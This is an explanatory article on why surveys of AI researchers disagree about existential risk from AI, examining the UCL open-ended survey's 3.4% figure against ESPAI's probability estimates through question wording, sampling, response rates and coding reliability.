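# How many AI researchers name existential risk as their main worry, and how answers differ by region

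## What existential risk means and how surveys ask about it

Two surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers seem to point in opposite directions on existential risk. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked researchers to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 3% of those who answered named existential risk. A year earlier, Grace, Stewart and colleagues had asked a different group for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similar outcome. The median answer was 5%, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

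The London study, called the UCL survey here, is based on 4,260 responses. The other survey is the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a series run by the research group AI Impacts. At least half of the ESPAI respondents see at least a 5% chance that AI ends or permanently cripples the human future, while almost nobody in the UCL survey calls this their main worry. These results can both be right because the surveys measured different things.

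### What counts as existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's future or of its control over that future. The Black Death may have killed a tenth of the people then alive, but it was not an existential catastrophe, because societies recovered. Living permanently under machines that people cannot overrule would be one, even if nobody died. The ESPAI wording covers both extinction and loss of control: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

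People who take the risk seriously describe several ways advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Humans might lose control of systems that are more capable than them and pursue different aims. Somebody might deliberately use AI to do terrible harm, for instance by engineering a virus. Or people might gradually hand over work, decisions and institutions until they could no longer take them back. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun reply that even a very intelligent machine would have no built-in desire to preserve itself.

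### Three kinds of question

Respondents answer an open-ended question in their own words instead of choosing from a list. The UCL team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" To count the thousands of answers, researchers first sort them into categories, which is called coding. The results show only each person's top concern. That choice reflects both how important the worry is to them and how easily it comes to mind.

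A closed question gives respondents a set of answers to choose from, rate or rank. The UCL survey also included one, which listed ways AI could harm people's lives, and the researchers most often ticked disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Grace and colleagues instead asked 1,345 respondents to rate how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Respondents can rate one scenario highly without lowering their rating of another, so almost all of them can score well. 86% thought the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, 73% thought so of AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and at least 30% thought so of every scenario. As Grace and colleagues point out, a respondent may rate a scenario highly because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or for both reasons,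 and the answers don't show which.

Respondents answer a probability question by giving the percentage chance of an outcome. This comes closest to measuring what they believe will happen, but it doesn't measure how much they care about it, how often they think about it, or which concern they would rank first.

Suppose a researcher who works on image recognition answers all three questions. She gives a 5% probability that AI causes human extinction, ticks extinction and six other harms on a list, and writes "misinformation" when asked for the one thing that worries her most. Her answers are consistent, because fake pictures made with methods close to her own already circulate, while she thinks there is a 95% chance that extinction never happens. But her 5% would match the median in a survey like ESPAI, she would count as concerned about extinction in a survey that used the list, and she would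 be among the roughly 97% in the UCL survey who named something else.

People do not generally worry in proportion to expected loss, and the UCL team did not ask them to. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still name misinformation as her main worry. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million, and misinformation would have to do a great deal of damage to match that. Perhaps she ought to worry more about extinction, but that is no reason to think the survey recorded her wrongly. Someone who puts extinction at 1% may still write it down, because nothing else would be so final.

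### What a list does to the answers

Survey researchers have studied how answers to open-ended and closed questions differ for decades, mostly with members of the public. Their usual argument for open questions, as *Can we trust measures of trust?* summarises it, is that they show what people think of spontaneously, without the bias introduced by a list of answers. However, more people skip open questions, and coding the answers adds errors. When given a list, people recognise things they would not have come up with unprompted, and they tend to choose from it even when their own answer would have been different.

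*The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes a split-sample experiment that Schuman and Stanley Presser published in 1979 and that shows both effects. Comparable groups of respondents received different versions of one question, so a gap between their answers could be attributed to the version. The question was what people would most prefer in a job. One version let them answer freely, and the other came with a card listing five things.

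| What people most prefer in a job | Chose it from the card | Gave a comparable answer unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Important work, a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| High income | 12.4% | almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | somewhat lower |
| Something not on the card | about 1% | nearly 60% |

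About one in six people chose advancement from the card, but fewer than one in fifty named it without the card. Most of the answers people volunteered, such as pleasant work or good conditions, were not on the card, and hardly anyone who was given the card added them.

Schuman and Presser tested whether their list was simply a poor one by building a new list from the free answers and running the experiment twice more. The improved list still covered only 58% of what people said in their own words, and differences remained in the categories that the two versions shared.

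The effect also varies between answers. The shares for pay and job security hardly moved, while the share for advancement changed almost tenfold, so no standard factor converts an open-ended share into a closed one. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a smaller effect in a poll after the 2008 American presidential election, which asked people which one issue had mattered most to their vote. The economy got 58% when it was on a list of five issues and 35% when people had to name an issue themselves. Existential risk may well behave more like advancement than pay, since many researchers would recognise it as serious even if it isn't part of their daily work. If so, a list would raise its share, but we can't estimate by how much from surveys about jobs and elections.

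The wording of an open-ended question also affects the answers. The best evidence concerns climate change, another slow, global danger. American pollsters have asked for decades what is "the most important problem facing this country today", and few people name climate change. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned about 900 adults to one of four versions of the question. With the traditional wording, 1% mentioned global warming or the environment. That rose to 7% when the question was about the world instead of the country, 14% when it was about the world in the future, and 25% when it was about the most serious problem the world will face "if nothing is done to stop it". With that last version, global warming or the environment was the most common answer, and mentions of the economy and unemployment fell from 49% to 10%. A larger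 follow-up attributed the change to asking about the world instead of the country, asking about the future instead of today and, to a smaller degree, adding "if nothing is done to stop it". Replacing "important" with "serious" made no difference.

The parallel with the UCL question is imperfect. "What one thing most worries you about AI?" doesn't include the words "country" or "today", so respondents could be thinking of the year 2100. Still, it is in the present tense and asks for a worry people already have. Asking about the most serious problem AI will cause the world if nobody acts would probably have drawn more answers about extinction, but it would also have measured something slightly different.

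Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, tested by experiment whether open-ended answers reflect what people care about and found that on balance they do. Kalton and Schuman lean slightly the other way, citing indirect evidence that answers chosen from a well-built list are sometimes more valid. Opinions can't be checked against an outside record, so experiments that compare two versions of a question can show that the answers differ but usually not which version is better. For that reason, Kalton and Schuman write, experienced analysts are wary of taking the bare percentages too seriously and prefer to compare groups who answered the same question. But differences between groups can also depend on the question's format. In the job experiment, men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement when they chose from the card, and the difference vanished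 when people answered freely. A gap between two regions could appear or disappear in the same way.

### Who counts as an AI researcher

The surveys also differ in whom they asked. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Müller (2025) describe an early survey they ran before Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. One of the groups they wrote to was the 100 most cited people in the field. ESPAI followed in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and mainly asked for forecasts. The UCL team had a different aim. They object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents have no special skill at forecasting, but think they are among the people best placed to make an informed guess.

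The UCL team had no ready-made list of AI researchers to sample from, so it identified them by their publications, as the ESPAI team had done. It compiled a list of people whose papers were posted on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and language. The list includes scientists in other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI and its uses. ESPAI 2023 went to people who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, a narrower group, closer to the technical core of the field. A chemist who used a neural network and posted the result could easily count as an AI researcher in the UCL survey but not in ESPAI.

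Other teams have defined AI researchers differently. O'Donovan and colleagues mention a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, who contacted only the corresponding author of each paper, and another of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 "AI experts", a broader term. Samples drawn from publications include company staff only if they publish. The UCL team chose arXiv partly because researchers in firms use it, but 77% of their respondents still worked in universities or research organisations.

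An extreme case shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard University event answered an adapted version of the ESPAI extinction question. Before the event, their average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the ESPAI researchers, and their median was between 40% and 60%. Small changes to the wording and answer format may explain some of the gap, as may the two years of AI progress between the surveys. But the respondents were people who had chosen to attend an event about existential risk from AI, not a sample of researchers.

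## How the University College London survey reached 3%

The UCL team classified answers from about 126 people as being about existential risk. These people were 3.4% of the 3,718 who answered the question, and less than 4% of the 99,516 researchers the team invited answered it. How well the figure represents AI researchers in general depends on whom the team invited, who answered, and how the team classified the answers.

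### From papers to invitations

O'Donovan and colleagues compiled a list of 165,226 authors from 43,325 arXiv papers and randomly selected 99,516 of those authors to invite. This is a strength of the survey, because everyone on the list had the same 60% chance of an invitation, whatever their views.

A doctoral student with one paper had the same chance of being drawn for the survey as the head of a large laboratory. The draw was open to all co-authors, not just corresponding authors. The 3.4% therefore describes people who publish on AI in general, rather than the most cited researchers or the much smaller group who train the largest models.

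ICRIER's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the programme of a webinar that the Indian economic research institute held on the survey, records that one discussant, Sadhana Sanjay of IT for Change, wanted to broaden the category "AI researcher". That makes sense if the aim is to decide whose voice should count in debates about AI, but the UCL list is arguably already too broad to show what the builders of advanced systems fear.

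The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, in English only, and the team did not pay participants. English is less of an obstacle for people who write papers in it than for the public. But writing an answer in a second language takes more effort than ticking a box, so the English-only rule may have affected the open-ended question more than the rest of the survey. Without payment, the main reason to reply was interest in the subject, and O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people willing to answer such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly.

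Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that the fieldwork came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The 3.4% describes opinion in the summer of 2024, so it doesn't include any effect that later AI progress has had on researchers' worries.

### The response rate

O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which they label RR6. The label comes from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, whose standards, AAPOR (2023), define six ways of calculating a response rate and ask survey teams to state which one they used. RR6 is

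RR6 = (I + P) / (I + P + R + NC + O)

where I stands for complete interviews, P for partial ones, R for refusals and people who broke off early, NC for people the team could not contact, and O for other eligible people who did not respond. RR5 is the same fraction with only complete interviews on top. The UCL numbers show how much the choice matters.

| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
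| Received an invitation | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Answered the open-ended question | 3,718 | 3.7% |
| Gave an answer coded as existential risk | about 126 | 0.1% |

The reported 7.6% matches the number of people who started the survey. AAPOR calls RR6 the maximum response rate because it counts partial interviews as responses and assumes that nobody of unknown eligibility is eligible. The eligibility assumption is reasonable here, since everyone on the list qualified by having written a paper. Counting everyone who started is more generous, because AAPOR separates partial interviews from break-offs, where somebody leaves before answering enough to be useful, and some of the 2,277 people who started but did not finish presumably left within a page or two. The share who completed the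 survey, 5.3%, is more informative, and the results are based on 4.3%.

More than nine in ten invited researchers did not take part. This would bias the results if those who answered differed from the rest in the views the survey measures, but a low response rate does not by itself show that a survey is wrong. AAPOR (2022) describes a disconnect between response rates and survey quality, with no consensus about its cause.

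We can work out how large such a difference would have to be. Let *k* be how likely researchers with this worry were to answer, relative to everyone else. Then

true share = 3.4 / (3.4 + 96.6 × *k*)

with the result as a fraction. If people who worry most about existential risk were twice as likely to answer, *k* is 2 and the true share is 1.7%. If they were half as likely, it is 6.6%. For the true share to be 10%, they would have to have been about a third as likely to answer as their colleagues. A gap that wide is possible, but anyone who believes in it should have a reason. Nonresponse could easily have halved or doubled the figure. It is much harder to see how it could have turned a common top concern into a rare one.

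Sampling error is a smaller problem than nonresponse bias. With 3,718 answers, the 95% confidence interval around 3.4% runs from about 2.8% to 4.0%. The interval is narrow because the survey is large (O'Donovan and colleagues think it is the largest survey of AI researchers so far), but a large sample doesn't reduce nonresponse bias.

### Who answered

The respondents were mostly academics, with 77% working in universities or research organisations and others in firms or the public sector. Tech Brew reports that 71% of respondents had a PhD. Many of those without one were probably working towards it, since doctoral students write much of the research in this field.

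O'Donovan and colleagues found that 8% of women and 4% of men named bias in AI systems as a worry. The overall share was 4.5%, so women made up at most about a quarter of those who answered the open-ended question.

The mix of workplaces affects the overall results because company staff had somewhat different concerns. They were more likely than people in universities and research organisations to name hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%), and almost none named harm to the environment. With more company staff in the sample, these concerns would have moved up or down the list by a place or two.

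### How the team sorted the answers

Of the 4,260 people in the analysis, 542 left the open-ended question blank. Among those who answered it, 3.4% named existential risk. They make up 3.0% of all 4,260 people.

The team first tried to sort the answers automatically with topic modelling, which groups texts by words that tend to occur together. The method works best with long documents, and many of these answers were a single sentence or less. The attempt failed, so the team read the answers and coded them by hand. Ananya Karanam, a co-author of the UCL paper, did most of this work. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam recalls spending a summer on thousands of answers and acknowledges that "subjective judgment shaped the codes and categories".

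A person reading the answers can catch meanings that a keyword search would miss. One respondent Karanam quotes mentions superintelligence, an AI gone rogue, HAL 9000 and Skynet (the murderous computers in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films), but only to say that they are *not* the worry. The respondent worries instead about people using much less capable AI for their own benefit and at others' expense. Karanam lists the answer as an example of malicious use, but a program that searched for those words would almost certainly have put it under existential risk.

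The team tried out 65 codes and refined them to 51. Each answer could get up to three codes. Although respondents were asked for one thing, many gave several. In one answer listed under profit-driven development, the respondent complained about the owners' motives, the neglect of the public good, the risk from more intelligent systems, and AI helping with intellectual work instead of doing the laundry.

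Somebody who wrote about unemployment and also mentioned extinction could count towards both, so the published shares add up to about 137%, or nearly 1.4 codes per answer. O'Donovan and colleagues write that only 3% of AI researchers "prioritise" existential risks. But 3.4% is the share whose answers mentioned existential risk at all, in the coders' judgement, and some of them may have put another worry first. Because the method counted concerns mentioned in passing, it would, if anything, overstate how many people prioritised them.

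With one main coder, the boundaries between codes are the weakest part of the procedure. The team defined malicious use as intentional harm by members of the public or criminals, and misuse as incorrect or inappropriate use. Yet the sample answer for misuse warns of a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds rather like malicious use. A second reader could have coded it that way, and the two largest categories would then look different. Existential risk is also hard to separate from alignment and control, disempowerment and advanced AI, which all had their own codes. Moving 20 answers in or out of the existential risk category would change its share by about half a percentage point, which matters for such a small category.

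### What the researchers named

The table lists the eight most common concerns, plus existential risk, with an extract from a sample answer for each. The shares and extracts come from Karanam, and the numbers of answers are calculated from the shares.

| Rank | Concern | Share | Answers | From a sample answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Malicious use | 10.6% | 394 | "how people deploy way more 'stupid' AI for their own benefit" |
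| 2 | Misuse | 9.9% | 368 | "a powerful tool which can be misused in the wrong hands" |
| 3 | Misinformation | 8.8% | 327 | "Fake news and videos being created for social media" |
| 4 | Impact on jobs | 7.1% | 264 | "Massive unemployment, as this time there may be no way out" |
| 5 | Public understanding of AI | 5.4% | 201 | "The inability of people to recognize that current AI is not intelligent" |
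| 6 | General societal impacts | 5.2% | 193 | "further polarisation/ division within societies" |
| 7 | Hype | 5.1% | 190 | "People overhype it or else see it as an evil" |
| 8 | Bias | 4.5% | 167 | "propagated bias, discrimination, and deepening inequality" |
| 16 | Existential risk | 3.4% | 126 | "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" |

With 51 codes, any single worry will look like a minority interest. Malicious use was the most common concern, and only 11% of those who answered mentioned it, but that doesn't mean AI researchers dismiss it. Existential risk, at 3%, came up more often than most concerns, since half of the codes in Karanam's table are at 1.9% or below. It was mentioned more than twice as often as environmental harm (1.3%) or the answer that nothing about AI is worrying (1.4%).

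Bias got 4.5% and privacy 4.0%, although both are established subjects of research and regulation. Existential risk's 3.4% is close to privacy's share, so it is weak evidence that researchers consider existential risk a fringe concern.

Karanam correctly stresses that existential risk did not make the top ten, but the order of the codes from ninth to twentieth place could also easily change if the team repeated the survey. Privacy, the performance of AI systems, regulation, and alignment and control are tied for ninth place at 4.0%. Existential risk is 0.6 percentage points behind them, a gap of between 20 and 25 answers, and only just ahead of overuse (3.3%) and profit-driven development (3.2%).

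Malicious use got three times as many mentions as existential risk, a gap too large to be explained by chance or a few debatable coding decisions. The gap grows when related codes are combined. O'Donovan and colleagues calculate that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. They call these worries about what happens "downstream", after a model leaves the laboratory and reaches its users.

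Grouping can also make a concern look more definite than it is. Karanam notes that few respondents who worried about misuse described a particular case or said who would be responsible. One person who writes "misuse" may be thinking of students cheating in exams, and another of terrorists building a biological weapon. The survey shows that many researchers see the danger in the people who use AI, but it gives much less information about how bad they expect things to get.

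### Researchers and the British public

The team expected researchers' opinions to differ markedly from the public's, and tested this using closed questions from existing British surveys. Between July and October 2023, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) asked adults in Great Britain about the benefits and risks of AI. The UCL team put similar questions to researchers the following summer. The table combines the ONS results with the researchers' percentages from Tech Brew.

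| | AI researchers, 2024 | Adults in Great Britain, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI has more benefits than risks | 54% | 14% |
| Benefits and risks are about equal | 33% | 43% |
| AI has more risks than benefits | 9% | 28% |
| Harm: misinformation and fake news | 77% | 68% |
| Harm: use of personal data without consent | 65% | 72% |
| Harm: cybercrime | 59% | 60% |
| Benefit: access to education or learning | 75% | 25% |
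| Benefit: access to healthcare | 57% | 31% |

Among researchers, 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, including a third of all researchers who saw as much risk as benefit. Among the public, the total was 57%, and another 16% didn't know. Despite their greater optimism, more researchers disagreed (four in ten) than agreed (29%) that AI should be developed as quickly as possible.

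The 87% also doesn't measure how many researchers dismiss extinction. A person can give human extinction a 5% chance and still consider AI beneficial on balance if she expects the other 95% to go very well.

The same three harms came top among researchers and the public, with the first two in reverse order. O'Donovan and colleagues call this convergence surprising, but there are several reasons not to rely on it too heavily.

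ONS asked how AI could affect "your life", while the UCL team asked about people's lives. A retired person has little reason to say that AI will improve her own access to education, even if she expects it to help her grandchildren greatly. The ONS results by age fit this explanation, since 44% of adults under 30 expected better access to learning, compared with 25% of all adults. The very large gap on education may therefore come partly from the wording and partly from who the respondents were. Britons with a degree were also more hopeful than average, at 35% for education and 39% for healthcare, but still much less hopeful than the researchers.

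If the broader wording made researchers more likely to tick benefits, it should also have made them more likely to tick harms. Yet they were no more likely than the public to tick cybercrime, and less likely to tick misuse of personal data. If they had been asked about their own lives, they might have ticked fewer harms than the public, so the close match could hide a real difference.

Nationality also complicates the comparison. The researchers worked in more than 90 countries, according to Karanam, but the adults they are compared with were all from Britain. A gap between the columns could reflect what researchers know about AI, or simply that many of them are not British.

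The comparison does not cover existential risk, so there is no British figure to compare with the researchers' 3.4%. The shared top three answers were chosen from a list, and all describe things that already happen to people. ONS asked respondents who saw no way AI could improve their lives to explain why in their own words, and some feared "unforeseen and irreparable consequences". But ONS gives no percentage for this group, and they were answering a different question.

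Researchers in this survey ticked some harms on a list far more often than they wrote about them in the open question. In the same few weeks, 77% ticked misinformation as a harm and 8.8% wrote about it when asked for their greatest worry. For personal data the figures were 65% and 4.0%, taking the privacy code as the nearest equivalent. Most of the difference arises because respondents could tick as many harms as they liked.

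Two further comparisons with the public drew on other polls. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), a survey of more than 4,000 British adults, included a question about how far AI systems should be able to explain their decisions, even if that made them less accurate. Researchers cared less about explanations than the public did.

Researchers and the UK public gave similar answers on training data once "don't know" responses are excluded. About 49% of both the public and academic researchers, and about 45% of industry researchers, said that companies should train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission. With "don't know" responses included, the shares were 37% of the public, 47% of academic researchers and 43% of industry researchers. The gap is wider on this measure because a quarter of the public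 answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers.

A fuller account of the survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), came out a year before the paper. Its summary lists thirteen findings, none about existential risk. Several are about how researchers see the public. Researchers tend to think that people lack knowledge about AI, and they want to involve the public more once the technology is in use than in earlier decisions about research. This fits the answers to the open-ended question, where more researchers named the public's poor understanding of AI than named existential risk. The summary also reports that researchers think it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits, even though most expect the benefits to be greater.

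## What the existential risk category includes and leaves out

The margin of error around the 3.4% comes from a standard formula. For a share *p* among *n* answers, the 95% confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.034 and *n* = 3,718, the standard error is about 0.003. This gives a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points and a range of 2.8% to 4.0%, or about 105 to 148 people.

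The formula assumes we know which answers are about existential risk. The share depends much more on how the UCL team separated similar codes than on chance.

### The neighbouring codes

Karanam concedes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI. The table shows that group and three smaller ones alongside existential risk, with the numbers of people calculated from the shares.

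| Code | Share | People | From the sample answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | 149 | "high-stakes decisions using AI without knowing that is aligned with our interests" |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | 126 | "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | 74 | "I think the most interesting one is AGI" |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% | 59 | "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" |
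| Disempowerment | 1.0% | 37 | "Eventual disempowerment of humans" |

The disempowerment answer is the closest to existential risk. Its writer expects people to lose power as AI systems become more capable and general, an outcome that ESPAI's question explicitly includes alongside extinction. But the team's definition of the code also covers a loss of meaning due to automation, which isn't obviously an existential catastrophe if people's material needs are met. The safety answer could come from someone who fears extinction or expects a string of serious accidents. The alignment answer applies just as well to a hospital relying on a badly designed triage system as to a machine takeover. It is hard to tell whether the person who finds AGI "the most interesting one" is expressing a worry at all.

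The existential risk code is also imprecise. O'Donovan and colleagues define it as fear that advanced AI "could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm". An accident that killed a million people would be catastrophic without being existential, so a stricter reader might remove some of the 126. The same reader might add answers from other categories, such as the sample answer for environmental harm, which warns that AI's carbon footprint could worsen global warming "to the point society fails".

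ESPAI has the opposite problem. AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that a question about both extinction and disempowerment doesn't show how much of the probability respondents assign to extinction itself. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments. A comparison of the UCL result with ESPAI's median should therefore at least add the disempowerment answers to the 3.4%.

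### What happens when codes are merged

Adding up the shares would count some people more than once, since one answer could get up to three codes. The published table gives only the total for each code, so we can calculate a range for the combined share but not an exact figure. The highest possible value is the sum of the shares, which assumes that no answer has more than one of these codes. The lowest is the largest single share or a third of the sum, whichever is greater.

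The five codes above add up to 12.0%, or about 446 people if no answer carried more than one of them. The largest code, alignment and control, is 4.0%, so between 4.0% and 12.0% of answers mentioned at least one of the five. The share would be as low as 4.0% only if every answer about alignment and control also carried exactly two of the other four codes, and no other answer carried any of them.

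Other worries grow in the same way when related codes are combined.

| Codes merged | Share with at least one |
|---|---|
| Existential risk and disempowerment | 3.4% to 4.4% |
| The same, plus alignment and control | 4.0% to 8.4% |
| The same, plus advanced AI and safety | 4.0% to 12.0% |
| Malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use | nearly 25% |
| Misinformation, manipulation, fraud, low-quality content, and content that passes for human | 8.8% to 13.4% |
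| Power concentration, inequality, profit motives and technology companies | 4.3% to 13.0% |
| Public misunderstanding, hype and treating AI as human | 5.4% to 11.0% |

Only the four codes about how people use AI have an exact or nearly exact combined figure, because O'Donovan and colleagues counted the answers that mentioned any of them. The table therefore doesn't support the claim that the team hid a leading concern if that claim relies on merging everything near existential risk while leaving the other codes split. It is also a little unfair to compare 3.4% for one narrow code with 25% for four combined, as readers of the paper may be tempted to do.

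Two clues suggest where in the range the true figure lies, but they conflict, and neither is strong enough to narrow the range. The four codes about use add up to 26.8%, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them, so few answers mentioned two. If the five codes around existential risk overlapped as little, about 11% of answers would mention at least one of them. However, the paper reports that 5% of researchers who think AGI is inevitable, and 1% of those who don't, worry about "existential risk/alignment". If the slash means "either", the share in the whole sample would be little more than 4%, and almost every answer with the existential risk code must also have had the alignment code. The 5% and 1% more probably describe a single code, but the wording is ambiguous.

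The coded answers would quickly settle the question, but the first version of the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's public record of the survey, from March 2025, contains only the report.

### Sixteenth place

Existential risk ranks sixteenth, only about 22 people behind the codes tied for ninth. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) gives a way to calculate a margin of error for a rank by testing one category against each of the others. A rough version of that test on the UCL shares, adjusted for the large number of comparisons, finds no statistically significant difference between existential risk and any code from bias, in eighth place, to deskilling, in 22nd.

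Merging codes changes the rank even more. A single code for existential risk and for alignment and control would have ranked somewhere between joint ninth and fourth, just ahead of jobs. All five codes combined could have ranked first, at 12.0% against 10.6% for malicious use, if the codes about use had stayed separate. A newspaper could have reported any of these rankings from the same answers. The share is a better guide than the rank, but it means little without the definition of its code.

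The counts also don't fully support the phrase "most worried about", because many answers named several worries. The codes total about 137%, which implies that between 18% and 37% of answers named more than one, depending on how many got two codes and how many got three. In *Coding Verbal Data*, a talk on analysing open-ended survey answers, Krippendorff warns that how often people mention an issue may have nothing to do with how they prioritise it. That warning is too strong for a question that asks for "one thing", but it applies to anyone who answered with two or three.

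### Would a second reader have agreed?

Krippendorff says survey statistics of this kind describe answers after they have been "filtered, distorted, and generalized by the categories adopted by the analyst". Counting thousands of sentences requires some filtering. He recommends writing coding instructions so clear that strangers who follow them get the same result, and testing whether they do.

In the UCL survey, one researcher drafted the first codes from around 370 answers, 10% of the total, and grouped them under 35 broader headings. The rest of the team then discussed and refined them. This doesn't show whether another person would have put the same answers into the same categories. According to *A Model-Assisted Approach for Finding Coding Errors in Manual Coding* (2021), the usual check is for a second coder to code a random subset of the answers independently. O'Donovan and colleagues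 report neither a double-coded sample nor an agreement score.

Such a check is feasible even when one person has done nearly all the coding. Pew Research Center's *Reliability analysis for open-ended codes* (2020) describes a project in which a senior researcher coded more than 360,000 answers alone. Five colleagues then recoded a sample of 57,599 and agreed with the first coder 94% of the time. But Pew's coders mostly had to spot gibberish and other bogus answers, which is easier than telling misuse from malicious use.

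Simple agreement can mislead when a category is rare. If two people each assigned the existential risk code to 126 answers picked at random, they would still agree about 93% of the time, because both would leave most answers out. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the agreement observed and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose the two coders choose 126 answers each and have 80 in common. They disagree about 92 answers out of 3,718, so they agree on 97.5%, which sounds excellent. Kappa is only 0.62, near the bottom of the band that *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, a review of statistical methods, calls moderate. More than half of the 172 answers that either coder put under existential risk would be in dispute, yet both coders would report the same 3.4%.

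Kappa can be low for rare categories even when coders mostly agree. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who judged 60 animals' eyes and agreed on 53. Kappa was 0.18 when nearly all the verdicts were "yes", but 0.77 when the same number of agreements was split evenly between "yes" and "no". Cohen's version also assumes that each item belongs in exactly one category, whereas these answers could have up to three codes. The team could treat each code as a separate yes-or-no decision, or use the extended kappa in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, which allows several categories per item and is presented with advice to check the score for each category. For existential risk, the most useful figures to publish would be the number of answers that both coders put in the category and the number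 that only one did.

The closest parallel, *Do AIs know what the most important issue is?* (Mellon, Bailey and colleagues, 2024), suggests how much coders might disagree. It used British election survey answers about the single most important issue facing the country, sorted into 50 categories, almost the same number as the UCL team had. After an hour's training, a second coder matched the first on 94.7% of a typical sample and 86.6% of a harder set in which each distinct answer appeared only once. Merging the categories into 13 raised agreement on the typical sample to 97.0%.

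The UCL answers are probably more like the harder set, since researchers who write a sentence or two about AI rarely use identical words. A mismatch of 13% would affect about 500 answers, four times as many as are in the existential risk category. Most of those disagreements would be between other codes, and many would cancel out. But errors don't have to balance for a category this small. If 1% of the 3,592 answers outside it really belonged inside, the share would rise from 3.4% to 4.4%. The share would fall by the same amount only if the coder had wrongly included nearly three in ten of the 126 answers in the category.

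### The case for reading by hand

O'Donovan and colleagues defend hand coding, arguing that people who knew how researchers were talking about AI in summer 2024 could recognise what an answer meant. For example, they grouped complaints about "black box" models with answers about explainability and interpretability, although the words differ. The answer that mentioned Skynet to dismiss it supports their argument, because the word alone doesn't show what the respondent meant.

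*Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019) describes a long-running dispute about whether interpretive research needs agreement scores. If the team studying AI researchers had only wanted to describe the range of their worries, one careful reader might have been enough. But its own paper puts a percentage in the abstract and uses it to argue that public debate has its priorities wrong. That makes the percentage a measurement, and readers can reasonably ask how much it would change if someone else did the measuring.

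Language models offer an alternative to relying on one human reader or a crude topic model. Haaland, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Economic Behavior Using Open-Ended Survey Data*, recommend careful coding for answers that explain a decision, but say that a question about which topics are on people's minds often needs less nuance and so favours automated methods. In the study by Mellon and colleagues, the best language model matched the original coder on 93.9% of the typical sample, almost as often as the second human did. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) reports less encouraging results from three language models, whose coding of German answers about why people take part in surveys could differ greatly from human coding. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in both studies. A current model would make a cheap second reader for the UCL answers, provided that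 people checked the cases where it disagreed with the first reader.

### How far the category can stretch

A second reader might well move existential risk up or down by a percentage point, but a category broad enough to cover most researchers' main worry would be too broad to mean anything. At most 12% of answers mention any of the five neighbouring codes, and that assumes the codes don't overlap. Adding everyone who worried about too little human oversight (1.9%), the speed of development (1.6%) or something too vague to classify (1.7%) brings the maximum to 17.2%. Some people who wrote about malicious use may have been thinking of engineered viruses. Including all answers about malicious use, even those about scammers and propagandists, brings it to 27.8%. Adding the whole of misuse brings it to 37.7%, which still leaves more than six in ten researchers who wrote about something else.

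## Why other questions produce much larger numbers

The UCL category reaches 37.7% only if it includes every answer about misuse. Grace and colleagues report higher figures from the 2023 round of ESPAI without broadening a category in this way. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents put the risk of an extinction-level outcome at 10% or more.

AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in late 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". They do not appear to have come out since, so the 2023 figures are the latest from the series.

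### The questions and the answers

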